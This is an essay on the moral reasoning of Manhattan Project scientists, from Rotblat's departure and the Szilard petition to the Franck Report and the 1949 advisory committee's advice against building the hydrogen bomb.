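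Wertenstein had the same calculations and lived much closer to the German army, yet he reached the opposite answer. He gave it before the invasion, so he might later have changed his mind, as Rotblat did. Still, his answer shows that a physicist could understand the danger in 1939 without thinking it settled what he personally ought to do.

### What people at Los Alamos could know by the end of 1944

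Soon after Rotblat reached New Mexico in early 1944, he began to doubt that Germany could build a bomb. The United States was still a long way from one, even though it had spared no effort and its factories were untouched by bombing. Germany was losing the war and could hardly be further along. Rotblat stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

Anyone else at the laboratory could have made the same inference, but alarming reports still came in. Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans were building strange structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium, and that Allied intelligence suspected a plan to fire shells full of radioactive material at London. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of the material. Sherwin remembered the physicist Philip Morrison telling him that Morrison, too, had been doing calculations about the movement of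 German supplies until quite late.

Better evidence came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. Late in 1944 its members entered Strasbourg and found that Germany had no large bomb project. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, says Groves became convinced of this at the end of November or the start of December. In a comment beneath Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, Norris says that Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. Wilson said that he and his colleagues did not learn how little the Germans had achieved until the war in Europe ended.

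Rotblat knew more than most because Chadwick, who led the British scientists and had moved to Washington, shared information with him. Other physicists still working on the bomb in January 1945 may therefore have sincerely believed that they were in a race with Germany. By May, everybody knew that Germany would never drop an atomic bomb.

The project's leaders had never made their plans depend on Germany. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting of the project's Military Policy Committee, at which members favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because they thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Several historians who have studied the documents found no sign that anyone systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. In March 1945 Groves recorded that he and the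 undersecretary of war had agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also said that anyone who shrank from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

None of this makes the scientists' fear insincere, since most of them had no access to such minutes. But a scientist who meant the bomb as a deterrent was building it for a government that had other uses in mind, and he had no way to make that government use it only as a deterrent.

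### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat said little in public about why he left Los Alamos for forty years, until an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him into publishing an article in 1985. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from that article, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in Los Alamos in March 1944, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt that the remark betrayed an ally. Talks with Niels Bohr also made him worry that an arms race would follow the war. Late in 1944, he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to go home.

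Groves's remark probably was not what made Rotblat leave. Norris worked out from Groves's appointment book that the dinner most likely took place between 25 and 29 March, and Rotblat did not sail until Christmas Eve, so he carried on working for almost nine months despite his shock. In e-mails near the end of his life, which a contributor to The New York Review of Books reported in 2005, Rotblat said that the intelligence about Germany had made him decide to leave. His versions of the remark also vary. In 1985 he had Groves call the Soviets the bomb's real purpose, while admitting that he could not vouch for the exact words, and in 1989 he had Groves call them only "one purpose". Groves might well have said the milder version at dinner in 1944, but it would have been much less shocking.

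Rotblat also asked why others had stayed. Security officers forbade him to discuss the matter once he had asked to leave, so he drew his answers from earlier conversations at Los Alamos and from others much later. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, and people who gave it thought that debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some wanted to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. He didn't claim to be better than those who stayed, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

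### Whether he was also pushed out

In 2012 Wellerstein heard Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argue at a public session that Rotblat did not simply leave the project but was pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had let him in only as a favour to Chadwick. In December 1944 the Americans and the British quarrelled over French scientists in the project who wanted to return to liberated Paris and see Joliot, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could make things easier for himself by sending home anyone on his team who was not British. Brown (2025) explains in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that Chadwick also had good uses for Rotblat in Liverpool, because nobody in England then knew more about cyclotrons.

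Rotblat's account conflicts with this at one point. He told Sherwin that Chadwick was unhappy about his decision, warned of unpleasantness with the Americans and said that he ought not to go. The two versions may be compatible. Rotblat insisted that Chadwick brought him the news about Germany in October 1944, and elsewhere he said that he asked to leave a few days later. That would have been before the French quarrel began, so Chadwick could have opposed the idea in October and welcomed it in December. But the October date surprised Sherwin, because the Alsos evidence came later, and Rotblat's memory for dates was imperfect. He told Sherwin that he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book places him in Washington on 25 February, on his way there. If he got the news in late November or December, he decided he wanted to leave at nearly the same time as Chadwick became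 interested in removing him.

Documents from 1944 cannot easily show whether Rotblat left Los Alamos on principle. When he asked to go, the head of security there produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. It included invented conversations with a woman he had visited in Santa Fe, and Rotblat could refute it because the agents had written down dates and places. The security chief conceded that the file was worthless but made him keep quiet about his reasons for leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true. Records from the time would therefore be expected to give his wife as the reason whether or not he left on principle, and the evidence for a moral reason is mainly what he said decades later.

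He may also have had less to give up than others. Philosophy of Science Portal's *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008) reports that he made no significant contribution to the bomb and complained of having nothing to do. A division head with a hundred people waiting for his results would have found it harder to leave. Rotblat warned readers in 1985 that he had left out personal elements of some importance. Brown concludes that the departure was far more complicated than the 1985 account but "no less noble", which seems fair. Someone may want to leave for a good reason while his superior wants him gone for a different one. Even if Rotblat had gone home purely to look for his wife, those who stayed would still need to answer his question.

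### Wilson's meeting

Wilson raised the same question as publicly as Los Alamos allowed. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", using the laboratory's word for the bomb. He modeled the title on solemn lectures he had attended at Princeton. Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of holding the meeting and warned that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson said it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

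He gave two accounts of the meeting. In the film he said between thirty and fifty people attended. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, from 1982, he remembered about twenty people in a very cold building, some time between January and April, discussing why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. In both accounts, Oppenheimer came and argued successfully for continuing. Delegates were about to gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and he said that if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible, they would plan a peace that didn't account for them. The military might then keep the weapon secret, so he thought the scientists should finish it and show it to the world. Everyone agreed and went back to work harder than before.

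In 1982 Wilson called this argument a "rationalization", and the dates support him. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945, and the delegates signed the charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test. If the scientists were hurrying to inform the founders of the United Nations, they missed the conference, yet nobody slowed down. Oppenheimer could have answered that nations would go on building the peace for years and needed to know about the bomb whenever it came, but that gives no reason for working day and night in the spring of 1945. Neither version of the argument supports bombing a city without warning, since the aim was to let people know about the weapon, and Wilson himself wanted a demonstration.

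Wilson came to regret not leaving when Germany surrendered. In the film, he said that, given what he believed before, during and after the war, he could not understand why he had not walked away. He said the idea "simply was not in the air" and that he and his colleagues worked as though they had been programmed. He knew of nobody who had left at that time. Rotblat, who had worked in Wilson's own cyclotron group, had left less than five months before the surrender, so the cover story for his departure seems to have worked.

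Wilson was a little hard on himself, because he had stopped to think. He called a meeting on the right question against his director's advice, then accepted a poor answer from a man he admired. When Germany surrendered a few months later, he did not raise the question again. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, said that most of the scientists' fervour had come from hatred of fascism in Germany, yet after the surrender "nobody slowed up one little bit".

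### Ending the war with Japan

The other new reason was that the bomb would end the Pacific war sooner and so save lives. Rotblat thought reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had helped persuade people of this. The argument was more serious than the one about the United Nations, because people were dying every day and American commanders were planning to invade Japan in November.

The argument that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan was also an argument for the United States to use it or credibly threaten to. Rotblat had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Japan had no bomb, and people on the project generally knew that it lacked the resources to make one, so there was no atomic attack to deter. A scientist who had joined out of fear of Germany and stayed to shorten the war with Japan was now helping to prepare an atomic attack rather than trying to prevent one. He might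 have been right to do so, but he needed to justify killing people with the bomb as well as building it.

In 1995 Bethe told The Christian Science Monitor that he did not regret his part in making the bomb, and that it had saved far more Japanese lives than American ones. American aircraft had been burning Japan's cities night after night, and he thought several more months of this could have killed as many people as the two bombs did. He said the bombings were tragic for the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that ending the war this way was better for Japan as a nation.

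Bethe's comparison depends on his guess about what would have happened without the atomic bombs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study Byers cites, concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before November, even without the bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Historians still argue about this. Even if the survey was right, many people could have died before November, so its conclusion does not by itself prove Bethe wrong.

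A more awkward problem is that Bethe treated the fire raids as if no one could control them. The government that ordered them would also decide whether to drop the bomb, and it could have stopped the raids or offered different terms. Bethe could fairly reply that he had no say over bombing policy and had to accept it. That is a reasonable explanation of his own actions, but it does not show that the government had only two choices.

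### Starting, continuing and hindsight

Fear of a German bomb could justify each month of a years-long weapons project only while the fear was reasonable. Similarly, a man who drives through a town at twice the speed limit because his passenger is bleeding has a good reason, but if the passenger turns out to be unhurt, he should slow down. He may have another reason to hurry, but he has to say what it is, and it has to be good enough by itself.

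The scientists who didn't slow down had some good reasons. Intelligence can be wrong, and after the shock of 1939 it made sense to want more than one report before relaxing. A large laboratory cannot stop overnight, and Rotblat granted that nobody could have expected Groves to close it the day Germany fell. The country was still at war, and colleagues were relying on one another. But these reasons justify taking a few weeks to reconsider, whereas Los Alamos sped up. Byers recounts that when a BBC interviewer asked Richard Feynman, one of the youngest theorists there, about it shortly before his death, he replied, rather ruefully, that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

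People who helped start the work arguably had a stronger duty to reconsider it than those who joined later. Rotblat told Sherwin that he felt "an extra responsibility" because he had proposed the British experiments on his own initiative, whereas others had waited to be recruited. He seems right, because someone who creates a danger for a good reason is still responsible for it after that reason disappears.

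Herbert York complained to Mary Palevsky that critics of her generation had known about the dead of Hiroshima from the start. His complaint is a strong defence of the people who joined, since Bethe could not know the state of the German programme in 1942 and it would be unfair to hold its failure against him. It is a weaker defence of those who carried on into 1945. Rotblat left before there was a bomb to drop, and Wilson called his meeting months before Trinity, so both could see that the original reason was ceasing to apply without knowing the outcome. Defenders of the bomb also use hindsight. When Bethe weighed the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki against those that further months of fire raids would have caused, he already knew how soon Japan had surrendered after the second bomb, which nobody at Los Alamos could have known in the spring of 1945.

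## Who should decide how a weapon is used

A scientist who kept working after Germany surrendered could still say that somebody else would decide what to do with the bomb. On this view, scientists find out what is possible and build what their country asks for, while elected leaders, who answer to voters, decide whether to use it and against whom. Much can be said for it, since knowing how plutonium behaves doesn't help anyone predict what the Japanese cabinet will do, and few people would want physicists to choose bombing targets. But some people on the Manhattan Project went further and concluded that scientists should not even try to influence the decision, which is much harder to defend.

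Szilard and Teller argued in July 1945 about who should decide how the bomb was used. By then the government had more or less decided to use it against Japan. The Interim Committee, an advisory group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should do so as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The next day Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Met Lab, briefed his staff on the committee's findings. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* traces the protest in Chicago to that briefing.

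### Szilard's letter and Teller's

Szilard drafted a petition to President Truman and sent copies to colleagues at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In his cover letter, he admitted that the petition had little chance of changing anything, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that many of them were inclined to say that individual Germans shared the guilt for Germany's acts because they had not protested. He found it hardly acceptable for those Germans to argue that protest would have been useless, even though protesting would have put their lives and liberty at risk. Scientists on the project risked only the displeasure of their superiors. Szilard thought secrecy increased the scientists' responsibility because the American people did not know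 that they faced a choice, and only the scientists, "a sample of the population", could form an opinion about it.

In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) said he had decided to do nothing. He had "no hope of clearing my conscience", and he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. But Szilard had not convinced him that using it would be wrong. Teller thought nobody could outlaw a single weapon, because the more decisive it was, the more surely somebody would use it in a real war. He saw getting rid of war as the only hope, and for that people had to know the facts. He also said the "accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in how to use it, and that this responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole.

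The Atomic Archive dates Teller's letter 4 July, the same day as Szilard's covering letter, which it prints as *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945). *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) dates Teller's letter 2 July, from a copy in Oppenheimer's papers. On either date, Teller was probably not answering the covering letter. He began "Since our discussion" and said he had spent some time thinking, but a letter sent from Chicago on 4 July could hardly have reached him in New Mexico and left him time to think that same day. He also did not mention a petition or the Germans. He may not have read the German comparison yet, so it would be unfair to accuse him of dodging it.

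The two transcriptions also differ on what Teller said he would do if Szilard convinced him. The Atomic Archive's has "quit working" and Wellerstein's has "keep working". "Quit" is more likely to be correct, because Teller had just said that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.

Although the letters were not quite a question and an answer, they take opposite sides on most of the same points:

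| Point at issue | Szilard | Teller |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong to drop the bomb on Japan? | Yes, in the present phase of the war. | Not convinced. Combat use might be the best way to show people that another war would be fatal. |
| What gives scientists a say? | They are citizens, and almost no other citizens know about the bomb. | Nothing. They only happen to be the people who made it. |
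| What follows from the public's ignorance? | Scientists must speak now because the public can't. | Scientists should press for an end to secrecy so that the public can decide. |
| Is a protest worth making if it will probably fail? | Yes. Germans could not excuse their silence that way. | No. Protest would not save the scientists' souls. |

Both men thought the public ought to know the facts, but Teller expected the government to release them "as soon as the military situation permits it", which in practice meant after it had used the bomb. That would be too late for the public to decide about the first bomb, though they might decide about later ones.

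Teller was right about the accident of having made the bomb, but that does not rebut Szilard's argument. Szilard claimed only the right of any citizen to tell the president what he thinks, not a right to control the weapon because he had helped build it. He added that citizens who know about a danger have more reason to speak than those who don't. Teller needed to explain why a scientist should have *less* of a voice than other citizens. He also gave his own view when he wrote that combat use "might even be the best thing". He sent a copy of the letter to Oppenheimer, who was advising the Interim Committee, with a handwritten note saying he believed they agreed on the main points.

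Szilard's comparison with the Germans also has a weakness, because it assumes that the bombing would be wrong. It is a powerful argument to use on a colleague who agrees with him and keeps quiet, but it gives Teller, who did not agree, no reason to change his mind. Szilard deliberately left what he called "arguments of expediency" out of the petition. Yet people who favoured using the bomb mostly did so because they expected it to save lives, which is also a moral argument.

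### The Franck Report

Teller believed that no agreement could restrain a decisive weapon, and the dissenters in Chicago had worked most on this question. James Franck, a refugee physicist and Nobel laureate at the Met Lab, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report, dated 11 June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, which was a good estimate, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American safety would then depend on an international agreement, which would require trust, and a sudden attack on Japan might destroy that trust.

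The Franck Report cited poison gas as evidence that restraint was possible. The United States had large stocks of it and did not use them, and polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using gas even if it won the Pacific war faster. The committee could not ask the public about a secret bomb, so these polls were about the best evidence it could get of what people would think. Teller might fairly have objected that gas was never decisive.

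Franck's committee proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance. The United States could still use the bomb against Japan afterward if those nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. Another of its arguments was about national advantage, and a general could have made it as well as a scientist. If there was little hope of controlling the weapon, the committee thought it might be better to put off even a demonstration, so that the United States could extend its lead before an arms race began.

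The committee's reason for speaking was close to Szilard's. Its members did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, but they had become "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". They also said that scientists could once "disclaim direct responsibility" for how people used their disinterested discoveries, but could no longer do so because the danger was so much greater. Greater danger is a good reason to warn people, but an odd reason for accepting responsibility. Unlike those earlier scientists, the bomb's makers had set out to build a weapon, and they would have had to answer for a much smaller one too. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), an edited version on the Federation of American Scientists' website, has a milder sentence, in which the committee only feels "compelled to take a more active stand".

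The committee had written in its report that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A military censor changed this in ink to warn against leaving the decision to considerations of military tactics, which removed the suggestion that soldiers were the wrong people to decide.

### The petition and the poll

Szilard finished the last version of his petition on 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 others at the Met Lab asked Truman to rule out using the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to decide in the light of the petition and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". The 70 signers included the physicist Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology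 division, as well as junior chemists, research assistants and a technician.

Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, shows that the petition did not rule out ever using the bomb, though people often remember it that way. Even the draft of 3 July, which is harsher about the "ruthlessness" of bombing cities, objected only to using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. No version asked for a demonstration. But Kirstein goes too far in concluding that Szilard did not differ significantly from the Truman administration. The Allies published terms on 26 July, in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them, so one could argue that Truman met the petition's first condition without knowing of it. However, the declaration did not mention an atomic bomb or say what would happen to the emperor, so people can dispute whether its terms were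 detailed enough. Truman also could not weigh the petition's moral considerations, because nobody showed it to him.

Scientists at Oak Ridge disagreed about how the bomb should be used. Howard Gest, a bacteriologist who worked on nuclear chemistry there, signed Szilard's petition and later found 67 signatures from the site in the National Archives. Kirstein describes a separate Oak Ridge petition, in which eighteen scientists asked for "convincing warnings" before any attack, and a counterpetition by the chemist George Parker and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, who called the warning unnecessary and said that parents with children fighting in the Pacific shared their feelings. Gest writes in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos.

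Szilard had told his colleagues they ran no serious risk by signing the petition. He was mostly right, though officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "important" and "not important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

Compton also had the Met Lab's scientists polled. Farrington Daniels, a chemist who helped run the laboratory, gave copies of the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff. Each person put the number of a preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

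| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
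| Give a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels estimated that about two-thirds of the academic staff voted, apart from two sections he did not poll. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), he was to ask about 250 people. Daniels dated the vote to "Thursday, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The bookseller places the vote before the Trinity test, and Thursday 12 July would fit. If that is right, the voters did not yet know whether the plutonium bomb would work.

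Nobody defined the "military demonstration" in the poll's most popular option, so adding up the middle rows does not establish that 83% of the scientists wanted a demonstration. Kirstein points out that the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target or be a euphemism for bombing a city. Someone who read it the second way might even say that Hiroshima was the demonstration. The poll does show that only 13% opposed any military use of the bomb in the war, and only 15% chose to leave the method entirely to military judgement. Most of the rest wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the bomb's full use.

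### The Scientific Panel's report

On 16 June 1945, the four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel advised the committee to use the bomb. They were Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they recognised an "obligation to our nation to use the weapons to help save American lives". They advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and asking them for suggestions on how to cooperate. They reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another: some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others thought that military use would save American lives and improve the chances of preventing war. The four men leaned towards military use. They could propose "no technical demonstration likely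 to bring an end to the war", and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

They ended by saying that scientists had no proprietary rights over atomic energy. They were "among the few citizens" who had been able to think about its problems, but they had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" it raised.

Very little of the four scientists' recommendation rested on physics. They could say with authority what a test explosion would look like and how likely a bomb was to fail, but whether seeing an explosion would make Japan surrender depended on politics in Tokyo. They also started from a sense of obligation, which is a moral premise, and whether an alternative was "acceptable" depended on how one weighed its harms. They did not discuss a blockade, a change in the surrender terms or Japanese deaths.

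The Panel's disclaimer does not quite contradict its advice. Stimson's committee had asked for the Panel's opinion, and the Panel gave it while warning that it was not an expert one. Franck's committee gave much the same warning. Everyone who wrote about the bomb that summer claimed to speak as a well-informed citizen, so the disclaimer is no reason to think that the Panel should speak and Szilard should not; they differed in that the government had asked the Panel.

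Officials gave the Panel's view more weight than the opinion of four citizens. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. Kirstein reports that R. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, later dismissed Szilard's petition partly because scientists already had representatives on the Panel. When Stimson defended the bombing in *Harper's* in 1947, he quoted the Panel's conclusion. Gest's excerpt from Stimson's article ends just before the Panel's disclaimer.

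Kirstein writes that Oppenheimer blocked the petition at Los Alamos because he believed that scientists should not try to influence policy. Yet a few weeks earlier he had signed a recommendation to drop the bomb. These positions were consistent if he meant that scientists should give advice through official channels, but under that rule only scientists chosen by officials had an effective way to give it.

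### When technical advice shapes the choice

A division of labour between scientists and leaders works only if scientists can report the facts without narrowing the leaders' choice. But when the four eminent physicists on the Panel said they could propose no demonstration likely to work, they left the secretary of war with one fewer option. Wellerstein notes that scientists on the project put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and no technical effort into using it to end the war without bloodshed. The Panel could propose no convincing demonstration partly because nobody had tried to design one. Decades later, Teller regretted that they hadn't tried.

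A demonstration posed practical difficulties. An account in the University of Chicago Magazine mentions the fear that the war would end before anyone could arrange for Japanese officials to attend. That may be right, but an engineer would normally want to see a plan before deciding it could not work.

Compton also influenced how officials understood the dissenters. When he forwarded the Franck Report on 12 June, he added his own view that delay would prolong the war and cause more deaths. Kirstein complains that Compton never mentioned the conditions under which Franck's committee would accept an attack. Two weeks later George Harrison, who chaired the Interim Committee in Stimson's absence, described the report to Stimson as opposing the bomb's use against any enemy country at that time.

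The best reply is that advisers can influence a decision without controlling it. The Interim Committee had reached its conclusion on 1 June, more than two weeks before the Panel wrote, so the four physicists probably changed very little. Stimson said that he had reached his view independently, and that "ultimate responsibility for the recommendation to the President rested upon me". Leaders also need frank advice, and they would get less of it if advisers had to answer for everything that followed.

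This is convincing about who made the decision. But Stimson's responsibility does not remove anyone else's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that one person can take all of. An adviser who recommends an attack should be ready to defend the recommendation, even if the attack would have happened anyway. The division of labour is therefore a weaker excuse for the four members of the Panel than for a physicist at Los Alamos who measured neutrons and offered no opinion.

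### Deciding about a secret

Teller wanted to shift responsibility for the bomb's use to the people, but in July 1945 hardly any of them had heard of it, so a scientist who left the decision to them was in effect leaving it to a few officials.

A defender of Teller could say that voters never decide such things directly, but elect a president to act for them, sometimes in secret, and judge him afterwards. No government could hold a referendum on a surprise attack. This is a good reply, and Szilard's signers accepted much of it, since they addressed Truman as commander-in-chief and asked him to decide. But it gives scientists no reason to keep quiet, because a president has more need to hear from the few who know what he is doing when the people he acts for do not.

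It also relies on voters finding out afterwards what happened, including what advice the president had, and the record on that is mixed. Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, with the signed copy in a separate envelope for people authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Groves. Groves kept it for about a week, then sent it to Stimson's office on 1 August, where, according to Gest, Harrison put it in the secret file. Stimson had returned from Europe by then, but Truman had not. Arneson later explained that sending it to the White House would have served "no useful purpose".

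After the bombings, Szilard tried to make the petition public, but Groves had it classified as secret again. An officer wrote to Szilard that he could only guess at Groves's reason, but that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project during the war. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

But Teller was partly right to expect openness. The government published a general account of the project within a week of Hiroshima. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the Franck Report in 1946 and the Met Lab poll in February 1948. Voters in that year's presidential election could therefore have known that many of the bomb's makers had wanted it used differently, though not that 70 of them had tried to tell Truman.

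### "Back to the Laboratories"

In March 1950, soon after Truman announced the crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, Teller made the same division of labour in "Back to the Laboratories", an article for the *Bulletin*. He wrote that physicists had been "out on a honeymoon with mesons" and that the holiday was over. A scientist's job, he argued, was to find out how the laws of nature work and how they can serve the human will. It was "not the scientist's job to determine whether a hydrogen bomb should be constructed", or whether and how to use it. That responsibility belonged to the American people and their chosen representatives.

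In 1945 Teller gave up any say in how the bomb was used, but he asked Szilard, Wigner and Franck whether they thought it "a crime to continue to work", so he still regarded building it as a matter for his own conscience. By 1950 he had left that question to the public as well, as Bridgman had done with the control of research. But representatives can decide that a country will build a weapon without settling whether a particular physicist should help. A parliament that legalises executions does not oblige every doctor to carry one out. In his own article Teller assumed that physicists had a choice, because he wrote it to persuade them to come back. That April he complained to a senator's aide that the attitude of the General Advisory Committee's members was hurting recruitment. He wanted more than neutrality from them and wished for a "clear-cut change of heart".

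By then the public knew that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, but the people and their representatives did not always agree. In a poll that March, 68% of Americans favoured seeking international control before going ahead with the bomb. On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations to produce it, before anyone knew whether it would work. A president need not follow opinion polls, and Truman may have been right. But the decision was his, and the public could not judge it because he kept the order secret.

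The physicist Robert Bacher, a former division head at Los Alamos and former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed with Teller that the people should decide, but he thought this gave scientists more to do. *The Hell Bomb* quotes a talk he gave in Los Angeles on 27 March 1950, in which he said that democracy depends on intelligent decisions by the electorate, and that citizens can make them only if they have the information. In his article *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he also criticised some scientists for apparently believing that a sufficiently frightened public would somehow end war. Teller had hoped for something similar in 1945, when he thought that combat use might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal. Bacher wanted to explain what the weapon could do and how likely it was to work. He was free to try because he had left the commission, whereas Oppenheimer still advised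 it and was under orders not to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public.

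## Whether the hydrogen bomb was too destructive to build

Teller said that scientists should not decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, but five months earlier the Atomic Energy Commission had asked its scientific advisers almost exactly that question. None of the eight who met to answer it favoured an all-out effort, and six signed a statement that nobody should ever produce the weapon. The six went further than Szilard had in 1945, because his petition objected to ways of using the atomic bomb, not to its existence.

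Someone who thinks a weapon is wrong to build whatever the enemy does needs an argument like this one:

1. It is wrong to kill huge numbers of civilians deliberately, even in a just war.
2. Nobody could use a hydrogen bomb without doing that.
3. So nobody could rightly use one.
4. It is wrong to build a weapon that nobody could rightly use.
5. So it is wrong to build a hydrogen bomb, even if an enemy has one.

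The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that using the bomb would be wrong to the claim that building it would be wrong, because a weapon can affect what others do even if no one uses it. Rotblat had relied on this effect when he hoped that an atomic bomb would deter Hitler.

### The advice of October 1949

The General Advisory Committee (GAC), chaired by Oppenheimer, met over the last weekend of October 1949, with one member, Glenn Seaborg, away in Europe. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the commission's questions, which included whether the United States would clearly use a Super if it had one, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the members that the Super's chief value would be "psychological".

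David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, took notes in his diary. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was flatly against the bomb on moral grounds. Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between a bomb of one size and a bomb many times larger. Conant replied that there were "grades of morality". Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi at first disagreed with Conant, but both had changed their minds by Sunday. Fermi had thought that the country had to explore the weapon, and that doing so would leave open whether to use it.

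The members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed the Super but supported other work on nuclear weapons. Their report to Lilienthal on 30 October recommended studying how to produce more uranium and plutonium, working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing with the "booster", a fission bomb strengthened with a little fusion fuel. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but its size alarmed them. Once a design worked, its makers could add more and more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and only what a plane or ship could carry would limit the explosion. The members wrote that nobody could use such a weapon only on military installations, so it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

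That wording makes it harder to draw a sharp moral line between the two bombs, because it treats the atomic bomb as already part of the same policy. The eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment" and wanted enough information declassified for a public statement, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

### "Never" and "in any light"

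Oppenheimer, Conant, Buckley and three others signed the majority statement. They argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh" any military advantage, that a Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and that it "should never be produced". If the Soviet Union used a Super, they wrote, American atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a Super would be. They thought that by not building the weapon, the United States could set an example and put some limit on "the totality of war".

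Fermi and Rabi used stronger language. They wrote that using the weapon could not be justified under any ethics that grants even a resident of an enemy country "a certain individuality and dignity". They called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments outside a country would very probably detect a test. If another country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

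The committee explained in its common report that the majority wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the bomb, whereas others wanted it to depend on how the Soviet government responded to a proposal. Each group's reasons would have suited the other's conclusion better. The majority wanted to renounce the bomb unconditionally, even though they had weighed its dangers against its advantages and new facts could change that judgement. Fermi and Rabi were willing to make renunciation conditional, but they wrote as though the bomb was evil in any light, which a Soviet refusal wouldn't change.

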